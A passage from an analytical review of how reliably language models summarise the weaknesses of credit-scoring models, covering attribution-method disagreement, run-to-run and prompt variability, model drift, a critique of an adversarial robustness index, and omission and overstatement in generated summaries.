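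The methods agreed less on the order. Kendall's tau for the eight shared features was 0.43, which means SHAP and LIME put 20 of the 28 pairs in the same order and the other eight in the opposite order. With so few features, a tau this high could easily arise by chance (p = 0.18). The methods shared only one of their top three features. LIME's top feature, the yes-or-no column for owning a home, ranked eleventh in SHAP's list.

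The prompt has room for only four drivers, so their ranking determines which ones the language model receives. Averaging the LIME and SHAP scores doesn't resolve the disagreement between the two methods. Suppose LIME gives one feature a score of 1.0 and SHAP gives it 0.1, while both give another feature 0.5. The first feature ranks higher, with an average of 0.55, even though it is almost irrelevant according to SHAP. Pratama and Tseng suggest combining the methods' lists of important features instead of averaging their scores, since the methods agree more on which features are important than on how they rank.

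The choice of attribution method seems to matter more here than the choice of credit model. Pratama and Tseng compared the five models inside the ensemble and found an average tau of 0.78 and an average overlap of 0.86 between the models' top ten features. Loan grade and loan-to-income ratio were among the top three features for all five.

Other studies have found similar disagreement between methods. On a dataset of German loans, *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) reports that LIME shared only six of its top ten features with several versions of SHAP. In an experiment with fraud analysts, *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021) found that LIME and SHAP agreed on 41% of the features used in their explanations. But *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) found high agreement on photographs, where LIME and a version of SHAP scored 0.92 out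 of 1 for agreement on signs.

LIME can also give different results for the same case, because it relies on randomly altered copies of that case. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found that LIME's results varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's across repeated calculations for the same case. If a language model receives only one average per feature, its summary cannot reflect any of this.

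### What an unstable sign means

An explanation usually states whether a factor raised or lowered the risk, so Pratama and Tseng measured how often each feature had its more common sign across the 100 applicants.

| Feature | Share of applicants with the more common sign |
|---|---|
| Loan relative to income | 79% |
| Venture purpose | 79% |
| Loan grade | 76% |
| Renting | 63% |
| Loan amount | 59% |
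| Income | 53% |

The lowest possible share is 50%, so the direction of income's effect was close to evenly split. The ensemble's predictions were also more sensitive to income than to any other feature. Pratama and Tseng consider this a warning sign, though they acknowledge that some of the variation is legitimate because income's effect can depend on loan size.

An even simpler explanation for such a split is that an attribution compares an applicant with a typical one. If higher incomes always lower the predicted risk, income will have a negative attribution for people who earn more than usual and a positive one for people who earn less. A perfectly consistent model could then produce a split close to 50%. The figure of 53% therefore doesn't show that the sign is unreliable for any particular applicant. Testing that would require recomputing the attribution for the same applicant or comparing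 nearly identical applicants.

Pratama and Tseng made a rough version of the second comparison. They sorted the 100 applicants into five groups and found that attributions within a group varied by more than their average size. But applicants in a group of about 20 can still differ widely, and variation measured relative to the average is inflated when the average is close to zero.

The split matters much more for a report on a whole model than for an explanation of one prediction. The statement "Income lowered this applicant's predicted risk" can be true and well supported, but the general claim "Income lowers predicted risk" would be wrong for nearly half of the applicants in the sample. A language model that generalizes from a few individual explanations could easily make the general claim, and no check against those explanations would reveal the error.

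### Accurate about the model, misleading about the decision

The four drivers in the prompt accounted for 72.3% of an applicant's total absolute attribution on average, so the prompt left out more than a quarter of the evidence. For a typical applicant, reaching 80% would take six features. A reader may nevertheless assume that the factors mentioned are the only ones that mattered.

A feature can also matter without having a large attribution. Past defaults were among the strongest predictors in a logistic regression model trained on the same data, but they ranked 16th of 17 in the ensemble. Pratama and Tseng attribute the low rank to the loan grade, which already reflects an applicant's credit history, so the record of past defaults adds little once the grade is included.

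Suppose a bank rejects an applicant whose loan grade is poor because of a past default. A faithful explanation of the ensemble would name the grade and omit the default, because the ensemble hardly used the default column. But that explanation would be misleading about the decision, since without the default the applicant might have had a better grade and a loan. US lenders have to give rejected applicants the main reasons, and this applicant would not learn from "loan grade" that the default had lowered their grade.

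A validator could also wrongly conclude that the bank could safely stop collecting data on past defaults. If it did, the grades might become less accurate, and so might the ensemble. Pratama and Tseng's account of the grade is plausible, and a validator could test it on a bank's own data by comparing the grades of otherwise similar applicants with and without a past default.

The predicted probability also has weaknesses, which a text that reports it accurately would pass on. In a sample of 500 applicants, the ensemble's probabilities differed from the actual default rates by about 12 percentage points on average. Changing the inputs by 1% moved predictions by 7.8 points on average and by up to 33. A text stating that the applicant has a 94% probability of default would match the ensemble's output exactly but convey far too much certainty.

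For a risk manager, these vulnerabilities are more important than the explanation of any one application, but the prompt contained none of them.

### What one case can establish

Pratama and Tseng report that they wrote in an earlier draft of their paper that the generated texts accurately reflected the attributions. The audited case is enough to disprove this, and it also shows that supplying signed drivers and removing randomness does not guarantee a faithful text.

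Their evidence is weaker for their broader conclusion that careful prompting is necessary but not sufficient. They write that they told the language model to translate the drivers rather than draw its own inferences. But their published prompt template contains no such instruction, and it doesn't forbid mentioning other features. It even asks for a comparison and a recommendation that go beyond the drivers. The case therefore tests a fairly loose prompt. The earlier experiments showed that better guidance in the prompt can reduce sign errors considerably, although it has not eliminated them.

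The case also cannot show how often such failures happen. Pratama and Tseng used the example that came with their software, which involves an unusually large loan. Even if they had picked the applicant at random, one failure in one attempt would be compatible with any true failure rate from 2.5% to 100%. They suggest generating texts for several hundred applicants and scoring them automatically, which would give separate failure rates for membership, direction and coverage.

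The case also provides little evidence about the language models a bank would choose today. The stronger models in the earlier experiments got far fewer signs wrong than the small ones. A better language model would probably have mentioned the $92,000 loan, but it would still have received only four drivers, in an order that differs between SHAP and LIME, and no information about the ensemble's missed defaults or unreliable probabilities.

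## Stability under repeated runs and attacked inputs

The credit-scoring system that Pratama and Tseng audited would have given the same wrong explanation on every run. Most language models vary more between runs, so a bank also needs to know how much a summary depends on chance, the wording of the prompt and the version of the language model.

None of these should affect what a summary reports, but a change in the test results should.

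| What changes | What the summary's content should do |
|---|---|
| Nothing (someone runs the same prompt again) | Stay the same |
| The wording of the prompt, but not its meaning | Stay the same |
| The version of the language model | Stay the same |
| The evidence | Change to match |

A program that printed the same paragraph about every credit model would score perfectly on the first three rows, and only changing the evidence would show that the program ignores it.

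### Repeated runs

The closest experiment to repeating a vulnerability summary is *NEURON*, in which a language model explained predictions of death among heart-failure patients. *NEURON* generated the explanation 30 times from the same SHAP attributions, patient data and clinical evidence. Every run mentioned practically the same clinical factors, which gave a stability score of 1.000, the maximum.

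That score depends only on which factors a text mentions, so it would still be 1.000 if a factor raised the risk in half of the texts and lowered it in the other half. A stricter measure, which requires the name, value and direction of each factor, averaged 0.718. Part of the shortfall may come from the scoring, because the researchers compared each text with a slightly different, recalculated set of attributions. The score for mentions may also make the language model look better than it is, since an ordinary program had already put the factors, values and effects in the prompt.

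The language model still added information it could not have obtained from its inputs. In some runs, a smaller model wrote that the patient was receiving the heart drugs dobutamine and dopamine, although the data showed otherwise.

Wang and Wang (2025), in *Assessing Consistency and Reproducibility in the Outputs of Large Language Models*, ran financial tasks 50 times each with three OpenAI models that are now outdated. To compare the summaries, they used a program that turns each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They then calculated the cosine similarity between the lists, which is 1 if the lists are proportional, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are exact opposites. The average similarity was above 0.94, while the length of the summaries typically varied by 8% to 15%.

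A high average similarity score is better evidence that a summary's topic is stable than that its details are. Replacing "raised" with "lowered" would probably have little effect on the score because it changes only one word in a long text. *NEURON*'s stricter measure is closer to what a validator needs.

Descriptions also tend to vary less between runs than judgments do. *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026) reports a test in which a DeepSeek model answered the same 44 questions about a scientific paper eight times. The average similarity between answers was 0.664 overall and 0.750 for descriptive questions, such as which data the paper used. Answers to evaluative questions varied more. In a validation report, the sentence on how many defaults a model missed should therefore vary less than the one on how serious those misses are.

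Averages can hide changes in individual findings. The scores of three language models on *QuantEval* (2026), a benchmark of financial questions, typically varied by less than half a percentage point over three runs. In *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026), a language model made each of 6,075 forecasts three times, and only about 4% of the variance came from differences between repeated calls. Both results suggest that answers vary little between runs on average, but an average over thousands of answers doesn't show whether the one report a risk manager reads would have been different if it had been generated again.

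*Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-5.4 screened 1,131 research records twice for a literature review. Of the 316 records that belonged in the review, it kept 261 in one run and 262 in the other, but it kept 29 of them in only one run. If two reports on a credit model's weaknesses differed in the same way, the second would omit 14 weaknesses listed in the first and add 15 others.

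Together, the two runs found 276 of the 316 records. GPT-5.4 missed the other 40 both times, so comparing the runs would not have revealed them.

A model can also reach the same conclusion through different steps. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) had language-model agents investigate invented problems in financial data. Claude Sonnet 4 made the same decision in all three runs for 84% of cases, but it used the same tools in the same order for only 26%. In one case, it quarantined a record with a negative trade price every time, but it called the tool that alerts a person in only one run. A different order of tools may be harmless, but in this case comparing only the decisions would not have shown whether anyone was warned. Khatchadourian also notes in *DFAH-Bench* that a repeated decision can still be wrong, since an agent may overlook the same fact each time.

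The rate of complete agreement also depends on the number of runs. If a language model mentions a certain weakness in 90% of its summaries, the chance that k runs all agree is 0.9^k + 0.1^k. For the same language model, this is 73% for three runs and 43% for eight. A supplier who advertises a rate of complete agreement therefore needs to state how many runs it covers.

Measures of stability should also count failed runs, because a failed run leaves a bank without a report. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026), a study of repeated data analysis, measures consistency only among runs that produced an output. In one setup, GPT-5-mini completed the analysis in 33 of 40 attempts, and the seven failures did not lower its consistency score.

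Averaging across runs reduces random variation. In Wang and Wang's experiments, combining three to five runs captured most of the possible gain in consistency. For GPT-4o-mini, the share of answers in the majority category rose from about 82% to 91%. Taking a majority can't remove errors that recur in most runs, such as the reversed signs for work experience described earlier. It can also make a doubtful judgment look settled. The language models' answers matched across runs 97% to 98% of the time, even for sentences where human experts disagreed about the tone.

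Variation between runs also allows a form of misuse that Wang and Wang call "G-hacking", in which someone generates several outputs and reports only the most favorable one. They consider the risk relatively low for most of their tasks because the outputs varied so little. But vulnerability summaries could be misused this way even if few drafts omitted a serious weakness. If each draft had a 10% chance of omitting it, a developer who generated ten drafts would have a 65% chance of getting at least one that did. A record of every draft would let an auditor see what the developer discarded.

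### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical text

A setting called temperature controls how likely a language model is to pick a token other than the most probable one. At zero, the model uses greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. Pratama and Tseng used this method, but the model's text can still vary between runs.

The underlying reason is that computers round numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add them can affect the result. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds 8 to 1,000, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

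Companies that run language models for many customers process requests in batches. The size of a batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which can slightly change the rounded results. These small differences can change which of two almost equally probable tokens ranks higher. Each token depends on the ones before it, so one different token can change the rest of the text. A bank's summary can therefore depend on how many other customers are using the service at that moment.

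*LLM Output Drift* cites a test in which one large model produced 80 different texts from 1,000 identical requests at temperature zero. The paper's own experiments ran five language models 16 times on each of three financial tasks. The table gives the share of identical outputs at temperature zero.

| Language model | Questions about annual reports | Database queries | Client summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
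| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite 3 8B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium | 56% | 100% | 88% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

The paper concludes that banks should use small models for regulated tasks because larger models are less consistent. Five models, only one of which has 120 billion parameters, are too few to establish this pattern. The paper also accepts an explanation based on batches, which concerns how a company runs a model more than the model's size. Following the advice could also do harm, since small models made many more direction errors in the experiments described earlier.

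A bank can largely avoid getting different replies to the same prompt by controlling the hardware and software. *Who Should Be on the Panel?* (2026), a study of trading agents, ran a language model on the researchers' own computers, with software that keeps each reply independent of other prompts processed in the same batch. At temperature zero, identical prompts produced identical replies in over 99.8% of calls, even weeks apart.

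Some models, such as GPT-5-mini, don't accept a custom temperature, according to *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*. Records of the temperature can also be wrong. Khatchadourian found that the logs for the Claude models showed a temperature of zero, although the program had never sent that setting to Anthropic. An auditor should therefore ask for the request that the bank's software actually sent.

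Identical wording is a stricter standard than a summary needs, because two texts can differ in every sentence and still report the same findings. *LLM Output Drift* also proposes counting only changes in cited sources and in numbers. A validator could add to that count changes in the direction of a finding, and findings that appear in some versions but not others.

### Reworded prompts

Two validators rarely write the same prompt. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) had language models label business texts and found that seemingly minor choices shifted the results by 12 to 85 percentage points. That range includes changes of language model as well as wording, so it overstates the effect of rewording alone. The researchers also warn that people could keep adjusting a prompt until they get the result they want.

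The effect of changing the prompt can be much smaller. In *Interpreting the Interpreter* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash simulated how traders would react to European Central Bank press conferences. The researchers wrote 15 versions of their prompt, ranging from swapped synonyms to substantially different descriptions of the traders. Most of the variation in the results came from differences between the press conferences.

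Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, tested more recent models. The agents received simulated monthly investment returns and eight series that might help predict them. They had to decide whether a forecasting model of their own would beat a simple historical average. Liu then changed the prompt by adding one sentence that presented earlier research as either encouraging or discouraging. The table gives the share of 160 datasets for which each agent predicted success.

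| Agent | Discouraging sentence | No added sentence | Encouraging sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 32% | 46% | 61% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 19% | 38% | 59% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 34% | 68% | 87% |

The data were the same in all three columns. The sentence added information, and a careful analyst might also give some weight to earlier research, but the encouraging sentence also led to more predictions of success on data with nothing to find. A developer who writes in a prompt that a credit model "has performed well in previous reviews" could similarly get a milder report from the same test results.

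Liu also tested an instruction to predict success only if the evidence was significant at the 5% level after accounting for everything the agents had tried. With this instruction, Claude Opus 5.5's false alarms fell from 34% to 3%, but its correct detections of a weak real pattern also fell, from 74% to 45%. GPT-6.1 Sol's detections fell from 59% to 6%. A bank that tells a language model to report only well-supported weaknesses should expect a similar trade-off, and it can measure how many real weaknesses go unreported only by using test results that contain known weaknesses.

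### New versions of the language model

A bank may keep its prompt for years while the provider replaces the language model behind it. To test how much the choice of model matters, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, had seven language models from different companies score 1,946 conference calls between companies and financial analysts on 13 measures, using identical prompts at temperature zero. The average rank correlation between two models was only 0.52, where 1 would mean they ranked the calls in the same order.

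The models agreed well on how positive a call was (0.85). They agreed least on the proportion of words that were specific, such as names and dates (0.23), even though the instructions gave an explicit rule for calculating it. The models counted badly, which is another reason to have an ordinary program calculate every number in a validation report.

Models that agreed on a score sometimes gave different reasons for it. Some models cited the same feature of a call but drew opposite conclusions from it. Pairs of models that both reported high confidence agreed no more often than other pairs.

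Boustanifar and Mansouri rescored 250 of the calls with the September 2026 successors of the OpenAI and Google models. The correlation between the two companies' models rose from 0.91 to 0.92 for positivity, from 0.68 to 0.73 for how clearly managers answered, and from 0.37 to 0.61 for the counting rule. Both new models also came closer to the correct values on the counting rule. But even when an update improves a summary, a difference between this year's report and last year's may come from the language model rather than the credit model.

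Providers may also change a model without changing its name. Liu could access GPT-6.1 Sol and Terra only under undated names, so he reran the original prompt alongside the later experiment. The false-alarm rates changed little, from 16% to 20% for Sol and from 44% to 41% for Terra. But Terra's detection rate on the same 80 datasets fell from 84% to 71%. The drop could be due to chance or an unannounced update, and a customer cannot tell which.

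### When the evidence changes

Liu's experiment also tested whether the agents respond to evidence. Only some datasets contained a real pattern, and the strongest pattern explained 1% of the variation in returns. The table gives the share of datasets for which each agent predicted success, with 80 datasets in each column.

| Agent | No pattern | Strongest pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% | 74% |
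| GPT-6.1 Sol | 16% | 57% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42% | 84% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40% | 44% |

The three commercial agents responded strongly, while Qwen3-32B, an older and smaller model, hardly responded at all. Its steady answers might have looked like a strength in a test that only repeated or reworded the prompt.

An agent can respond strongly without being accurate. Liu compared the agents with a conventional statistical test that raised the same number of false alarms. None of the commercial agents was clearly better than the test at detecting the pattern, and Qwen3-32B was worse.

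For written summaries, the best evidence on this question comes from an experiment in which Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues reversed the attributions. The summaries kept some of the original signs, so they were too stable. A bank could run a milder version by changing one number in its table, such as raising the miss rate for renters from 14% to 45%, and checking that the new summary mentions renters and is otherwise unchanged. Khatchadourian recommends deciding before such a test which outputs should change.

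### An index of how explanations change under attack

An attack on a credit model changes its inputs, so it also changes the evidence. Baviskar proposed vulnerability summaries in a paper dated 19 December 2025, and in the same paper used a language model to track how explanations change under attack. The attack raised expected loss by about 5% and lowered AUROC.

Expected loss is the credit model's predicted probability of default multiplied by the amount owed and by the share of that amount the bank would lose. The rise therefore means that the attacked model predicted higher losses, not that more borrowers defaulted. A summary stating that the attack "would cost the bank 5% more" would be wrong.

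The paper also introduces a Semantic Robustness Index, meant to measure how much the attack changes the model's reasoning, as described by a language model. The paper reports that the index fell under attack but gives no values. It also doesn't name the language model or include any of its summaries, so readers cannot judge whether they were faithful.

Five days later, Baviskar (2025), in *Conditional Adversarial Fragility in Financial Machine Learning under Macroeconomic Stress*, published a formula:

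index = (cosine similarity + rank correlation + language-model score) / 3

The cosine similarity compares a loan's SHAP attributions before and after the attack. The rank correlation compares how the features rank by importance. For the last part, a program turns both sets of attributions into short explanations, and a language model rates their consistency from 0 to 1.

Baviskar proposes closer monitoring if the index falls below 0.75, manual review below 0.65 and taking the model out of use below 0.50. Baviskar doesn't explain the choice of thresholds, but describes the index as exploratory and as a supplement to other measures.

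The test used LendingClub loans from 2014 and 2015. Baviskar used the VIX, an index of expected swings in US share prices, to split the loans into a calm and a stressed period, and trained a separate credit model for each. The attack was twice as strong as in the earlier paper.

| Part of the index | Calm | Stress |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| Rank correlation | 0.89 | 0.64 |
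| Language-model score | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| Index | 0.90 | 0.68 |

All three parts come from the same SHAP attributions, so they are not independent, although Baviskar argues that they support each other because they are. The language model received no other evidence about the credit model. In this test, it added practically nothing to the other two parts, which are simple calculations. Without the language model's score, their average would be 0.905 in the calm period and 0.685 in the stressed one, which would lead to the same actions.

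Its score also depends on the wording of its prompt, which Baviskar acknowledges but doesn't test. *FinReasoning* (2026), a benchmark for financial research reports, tests this on its own LLM judge by rephrasing the prompt without changing the criteria.

The index can also miss an important change. The applicant in the invented credit model had attributions of +15, −8, +6 and +2 points. Suppose an attack turns the −8 for a long credit history into +8. The cosine similarity drops to 0.61, but the features keep the same order by size, so the rank correlation is 1. If the language model rates consistency at 0.8, the index is 0.80 and triggers no action, although the second most important factor now has the opposite effect.

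If an attack changes the attributions, a faithful summary has to change too, so a low index is not a fault in the summary. The index therefore describes the credit model and is not evidence that a language model can report that model's weaknesses correctly.

### Whether the index gives an early warning

Both papers suggest that explanations change before performance falls, so the index could give a bank early warning. The earlier paper reports no SHAP or index values to support this. The later paper compares a 24.4% fall in the index with an 8.77% fall in AUROC and infers that the attack disrupts the model's reasoning first.

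The two percentages come from different comparisons. The index was 24.4% lower in the stressed period than in the calm period, with an attack in both. Within the stressed period, AUROC was 8.77% lower on attacked inputs than on clean inputs.

Using the same comparison for both measures would not settle the matter. The index should be about 1 when inputs are unchanged, so the attack lowered it by roughly 32% in the stressed period. A useless model has an AUROC of 0.5, so the fall of 0.0877 covers 17.5% of the distance from perfect to useless. Choosing a fair percentage is a matter of judgment. More importantly, all of these figures come from one attack strength, so a larger fall in one measure does not show that it falls earlier as attacks get stronger.

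To find out whether the index or AUROC falls first, a tester would raise the attack strength in small steps from zero and calculate both on the same loans at each step. The tester would set the alarm levels in advance, for example an index below 0.75 and a fall in AUROC of 0.02. The index gives an early warning if it reaches its alarm level at a weaker attack than AUROC does, and does so for several credit models. The tester would also apply random changes of the same size as a control, because an index that reaches its alarm level under harmless noise is of little use.

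The earlier paper contains half of this test, with figures for AUROC only:

| Attack strength | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7350 |
| 0.01 | about 0.712 |
| 0.05 | 0.6575 |
| 0.10 | about 0.56 |

AUROC had already fallen by about 0.023 at the weakest attack, which had a strength of 0.01. To give an earlier warning than an alarm set to go off when AUROC falls by 0.02, the index would have to change under even weaker attacks.

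The idea behind the claim is sensible, because attributions are available immediately, while a bank can calculate AUROC only after it knows which borrowers defaulted, which can take years. But the index needs both the original and the manipulated version of each application, so the bank can calculate it in a test but not in a real attack, when it receives only the manipulated version.

### An abstract that disagrees with its tables

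According to the later paper's abstract, attacks did substantially more damage in the stressed period "across predictive performance, economic loss, and tail-risk measures." An abstract summarizes test results, so a reader can check it as they would a vulnerability summary. The table compares the effects of the attack, with the numbers of missed defaults calculated from the published rates and the 2,000 test loans in each period.

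| Effect of the attack | Calm | Stress | Worse in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in AUROC | 0.0446 | 0.0877 | Stress |
| Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | 40.5 | 38.2 | Calm |
| Rise in expected loss | 212.5% | 197.8% | Calm |
| Change in value-at-risk | 0.0000 | −0.0002 | Neither |
| Extra missed defaults, "balanced" cutoff | 5 | 15 | Stress |
| Extra missed defaults, "conservative" cutoff | 15 | 15 | Neither |
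| Extra missed defaults, "high-risk" cutoff | 15 | 17 | Stress, slightly |

The abstract is right about AUROC but gets the direction of the change in economic loss wrong. Its claim about tail risk is unsupported, because value-at-risk, the loss that 95% of loans stay below, barely changed. A manager who read only the abstract would miss that Baviskar's results section describes the dollar losses as comparable and the tail measures as stable.

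The paper suggests that value-at-risk stayed stable because the attack mainly shifts average losses. A simpler explanation is that value-at-risk was already near its maximum. More than 17% of the loans defaulted, and the clean models identified them almost perfectly, so the riskiest 5% of loans probably had predicted default probabilities close to 100% before the attack.

The abstract also reports "markedly higher false negative rates under stress", meaning more missed defaults. The main evidence for this is an almost threefold difference at the balanced cutoff, where the attack caused 15 additional missed defaults in the stress period and 5 in the other period. At the other two cutoffs, it caused about the same number of additional misses in each period.

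The cutoffs don't fit their description. The conservative one supposedly flags the riskiest 10% of loans, or 200 of 2,000. The calm test data had about 348 defaults, so this cutoff would have to miss at least 148 of them, or 43%, but the paper reports a miss rate of 2.9% before the attack. The published figures suggest that the cutoffs may instead be predicted probabilities of 50%, 90% and 95%, which would explain the results before the attack. At 50%, the published miss rates correspond to 3 and 6 loans, exactly the numbers of errors implied by the published accuracies.

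Even the difference in AUROC may not be due to economic stress, because Baviskar trained one model per period and the stressed period had about 39% fewer loans. Training several models on random samples of equal size from each period would show whether the difference persists.

### A perfect score as a warning sign

Before the attack, both credit models had an AUROC of 1.0000, an essentially perfect score. The paper attributes this to "the high separability of the sampled features" and treats it as a clean baseline for measuring the attack's effect.

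A more likely explanation is leaked outcome data, meaning inputs that became available only after the event the model is supposed to predict. Public LendingClub files include fields that reveal the outcome in this way, such as the payments received so far and the money recovered after a default. Without fields recorded later, results on these loans are far lower. AlMarri and colleagues' LightGBM model, the same type that Baviskar used, reached 0.73.

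This is an inference, because the paper doesn't list the features. But real borrowers lose their jobs, fall ill or separate for reasons that don't appear in a loan application, so a perfect ranking of 2,000 of them is hard to explain in any other way.

If the data did leak, the attack would have altered fields that don't exist when someone applies for a loan, and the index would describe how a model explains outcomes that its inputs already reveal. Neither would show much about a credit model that a bank could use. A validator could settle the question by listing when each field was recorded, removing those recorded after the loan decision, and retraining the models.

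## What summaries leave out, overstate or frame differently

A reader who has the tables can correct Baviskar's abstract claim by claim. Checking each claim works less well when every sentence is defensible but the summary still gives the wrong impression. Suppose the test report on the invented credit model contains the sentence "In the test data, the model missed 18 of 40 defaults among self-employed borrowers", and a summary shortens it to "The model struggles with self-employed borrowers." The summary doesn't contradict the report, but it omits the sample size, presents one test result as a permanent trait, and uses the word "struggles", which could describe a miss rate of 25% as well as one of 45%.

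Nobody appears to have measured how often language models omit, overstate or reframe findings in reports on whole predictive models. The evidence comes from company filings, scientific papers, news, security reports and explanations of single predictions, so applying it to vulnerability summaries is an inference.

### Omissions and lost qualifications

Company filings are probably the closest of these to a validation report, since they also combine a few important figures with many conditions for interpreting them. For *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had language models summarize management's discussion of results in 300 quarterly filings by large US companies. The summaries were about 4% as long as the originals. The researchers labeled each fact in the filings as a headline result, routine background or context (such as a caveat, a comparison or an offsetting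 development). Context made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% of those in the summaries. The loss was smaller for transcripts of earnings calls, which are shorter, so summaries of long validation reports may be especially likely to omit context.

To test whether the missing context mattered, Lee and colleagues had two other language models classify each text as supporting a positive, neutral or negative view of the company. The classification changed for 31.5% of the filings when the models read summaries that GPT-5.4 mini wrote from a simple prompt, compared with 7.0% when they reread the full filing. Putting omitted context back restored the original classification in 37% of the changed cases, compared with 16% to 19% for adding the same number of routine or random facts.

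Every summary has to omit something, but when the prompt asked for the caveats and comparisons needed to interpret each point, the share of changed answers fell to 21.2% with almost no change in summary length. Language models gave all the answers, so the effect on human readers may differ. Pratama and Tseng's coverage check would not detect missing caveats or comparisons, because it covers only the main finding and not the conditions attached to it.

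Changing a single word can also remove a qualification. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had language models rewrite scientific findings in newspaper style and paraphrase sentences from radiology reports. An LLM judge then decided which version expressed more certainty. It agreed with the average human rater better than individual raters did, although the raters often disagreed with one another. The table gives the share of sentences whose certainty changed.

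| Language model | News style: raised | News style: lowered | Radiology: raised | Radiology: lowered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 15% | 31% | 16% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32% | 24% | 17% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50% | 20% | 16% | 3% |

The radiology results are probably a better guide to an internal report, because asking for newspaper style tends to produce strong wording. In the radiology results, all three models raised certainty more often than they lowered it. Smaller models from the same companies were sometimes better and sometimes worse, which suggests that a more capable model will not necessarily solve the problem.

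Belem and colleagues also tested five smaller or older models on tasks that used 500 whole abstracts and included summarizing. These models changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims and raised it 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. The researchers have not yet checked this version of the judge against human ratings.

These errors can accumulate over several rewrites. Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences in its first paraphrase and of 40% by the fifth. A bank could create a similar chain by using a language model to condense a validation report into a committee paper, and then that paper into a page for the board.

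### Conclusions broader than the evidence

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original texts, which were 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles. They counted a conclusion as generalized if it had at least one of these features:

- It described a whole category of people or things without a number or a word such as "many".
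- It reported a result in the present tense.
- It recommended an action.

"The model struggles with self-employed borrowers" would count as a broader conclusion just because it is in the present tense. This standard is strict, since few readers would notice a change from "was associated" to "is associated", and Peters and Chin-Yee did not assess whether the broader conclusions were justified. But tense matters in a validation report, because a result on last year's loans may no longer hold.

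Across all models, the odds of a generalized conclusion were about twice as high in the summaries as in the abstracts. The next table shows how many of 100 summaries of medical abstracts contained a generalization absent from the original. One prompt was a simple request for a summary, and the other added an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Language model | Simple prompt | Prompt asking for accuracy |
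|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 | 61 |
| DeepSeek | 29 | 67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 | 8 |

Asking for accuracy made the problem worse for every model in the table except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Across all models that received both prompts, it raised the odds of a generalized conclusion by a factor of 1.9 (95% interval 1.1 to 3.3). Peters and Chin-Yee suggest, but did not test, that mentioning inaccuracies may make them more likely, much as people who try not to think of something often think of it more.

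More specific instructions seem to work better. In experiments by Belem and colleagues, instructions to preserve the meaning and add nothing unsupported reduced both increases and decreases in certainty, but only an explicit instruction to preserve certainty brought the two roughly into balance. Together, these instructions cut the share of news-style sentences with altered certainty from 64% to 42%. A bank would therefore do better to name what the summary must keep, such as sample sizes, intervals and test dates, than to ask for accuracy in general, though it should still expect many changes.

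The evidence on temperature is contradictory. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a generalized conclusion were 76% lower at temperature zero than at 0.7. Belem and colleagues found that always picking the most probable token, as a model does at temperature zero, led to more changes in certainty, mostly increases. The two studies measured different things in different models, but a bank still has little reason to rely on temperature zero to prevent overstatement.

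Most of the newer models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested did worse than the older ones, though the Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the original abstracts. All ten models are now outdated, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with current ones. The results for GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash show that a related problem persisted into 2026.

One possible cause is that language models find broad claims more convincing than people do. According to *Generics in science communication* (2026), the models rated scientific conclusions, including generic ones, higher than both laypeople and experts did.

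### Likelihood, uncertainty and severity

A summary often replaces a number with a word such as "likely" or "severe". Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested this step with simulated predictions. They gave nine language models 100 probability estimates for an event, such as a flood, and had each model pick one of seven phrases for the event's likelihood and one of seven for the prediction's uncertainty.

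GPT-5.4 described likelihood well, using phrases that differed from experts' definitions by 8 percentage points on average. Most of the other models, which were smaller, were off by 24 to 41 points and tended to overstate likelihood. GPT-5.4 was worse at describing uncertainty, scoring only 0.37 on a scale where 1 is best, or 0.57 with a different measure of uncertainty. All nine models kept to moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain", and giving them the exact parameters of each prediction did not help.

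The low scores are partly due to the test, which penalized models for leaving phrases unused. Even the least certain simulated prediction had a standard deviation of only about 7 percentage points, so a careful writer would not have called any of the predictions "completely uncertain". Still, the result is a good reason to print intervals in a vulnerability summary, because "somewhat uncertain" could describe both the miss rate for self-employed borrowers (interval 31 to 60%) and the rate for other borrowers (interval 9 to 20%).

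The closest test of how well models judge severity comes from computer security, where "vulnerability" means a flaw that an attacker can exploit. Feng, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Narratives Mislead*, gave eight language models 240 reports of such flaws by outside researchers. They asked the models to rate each flaw's severity from 0 to 10 on a standard scale, then compared these ratings with the ones that the software's makers and the researchers who reported the flaws had agreed on.

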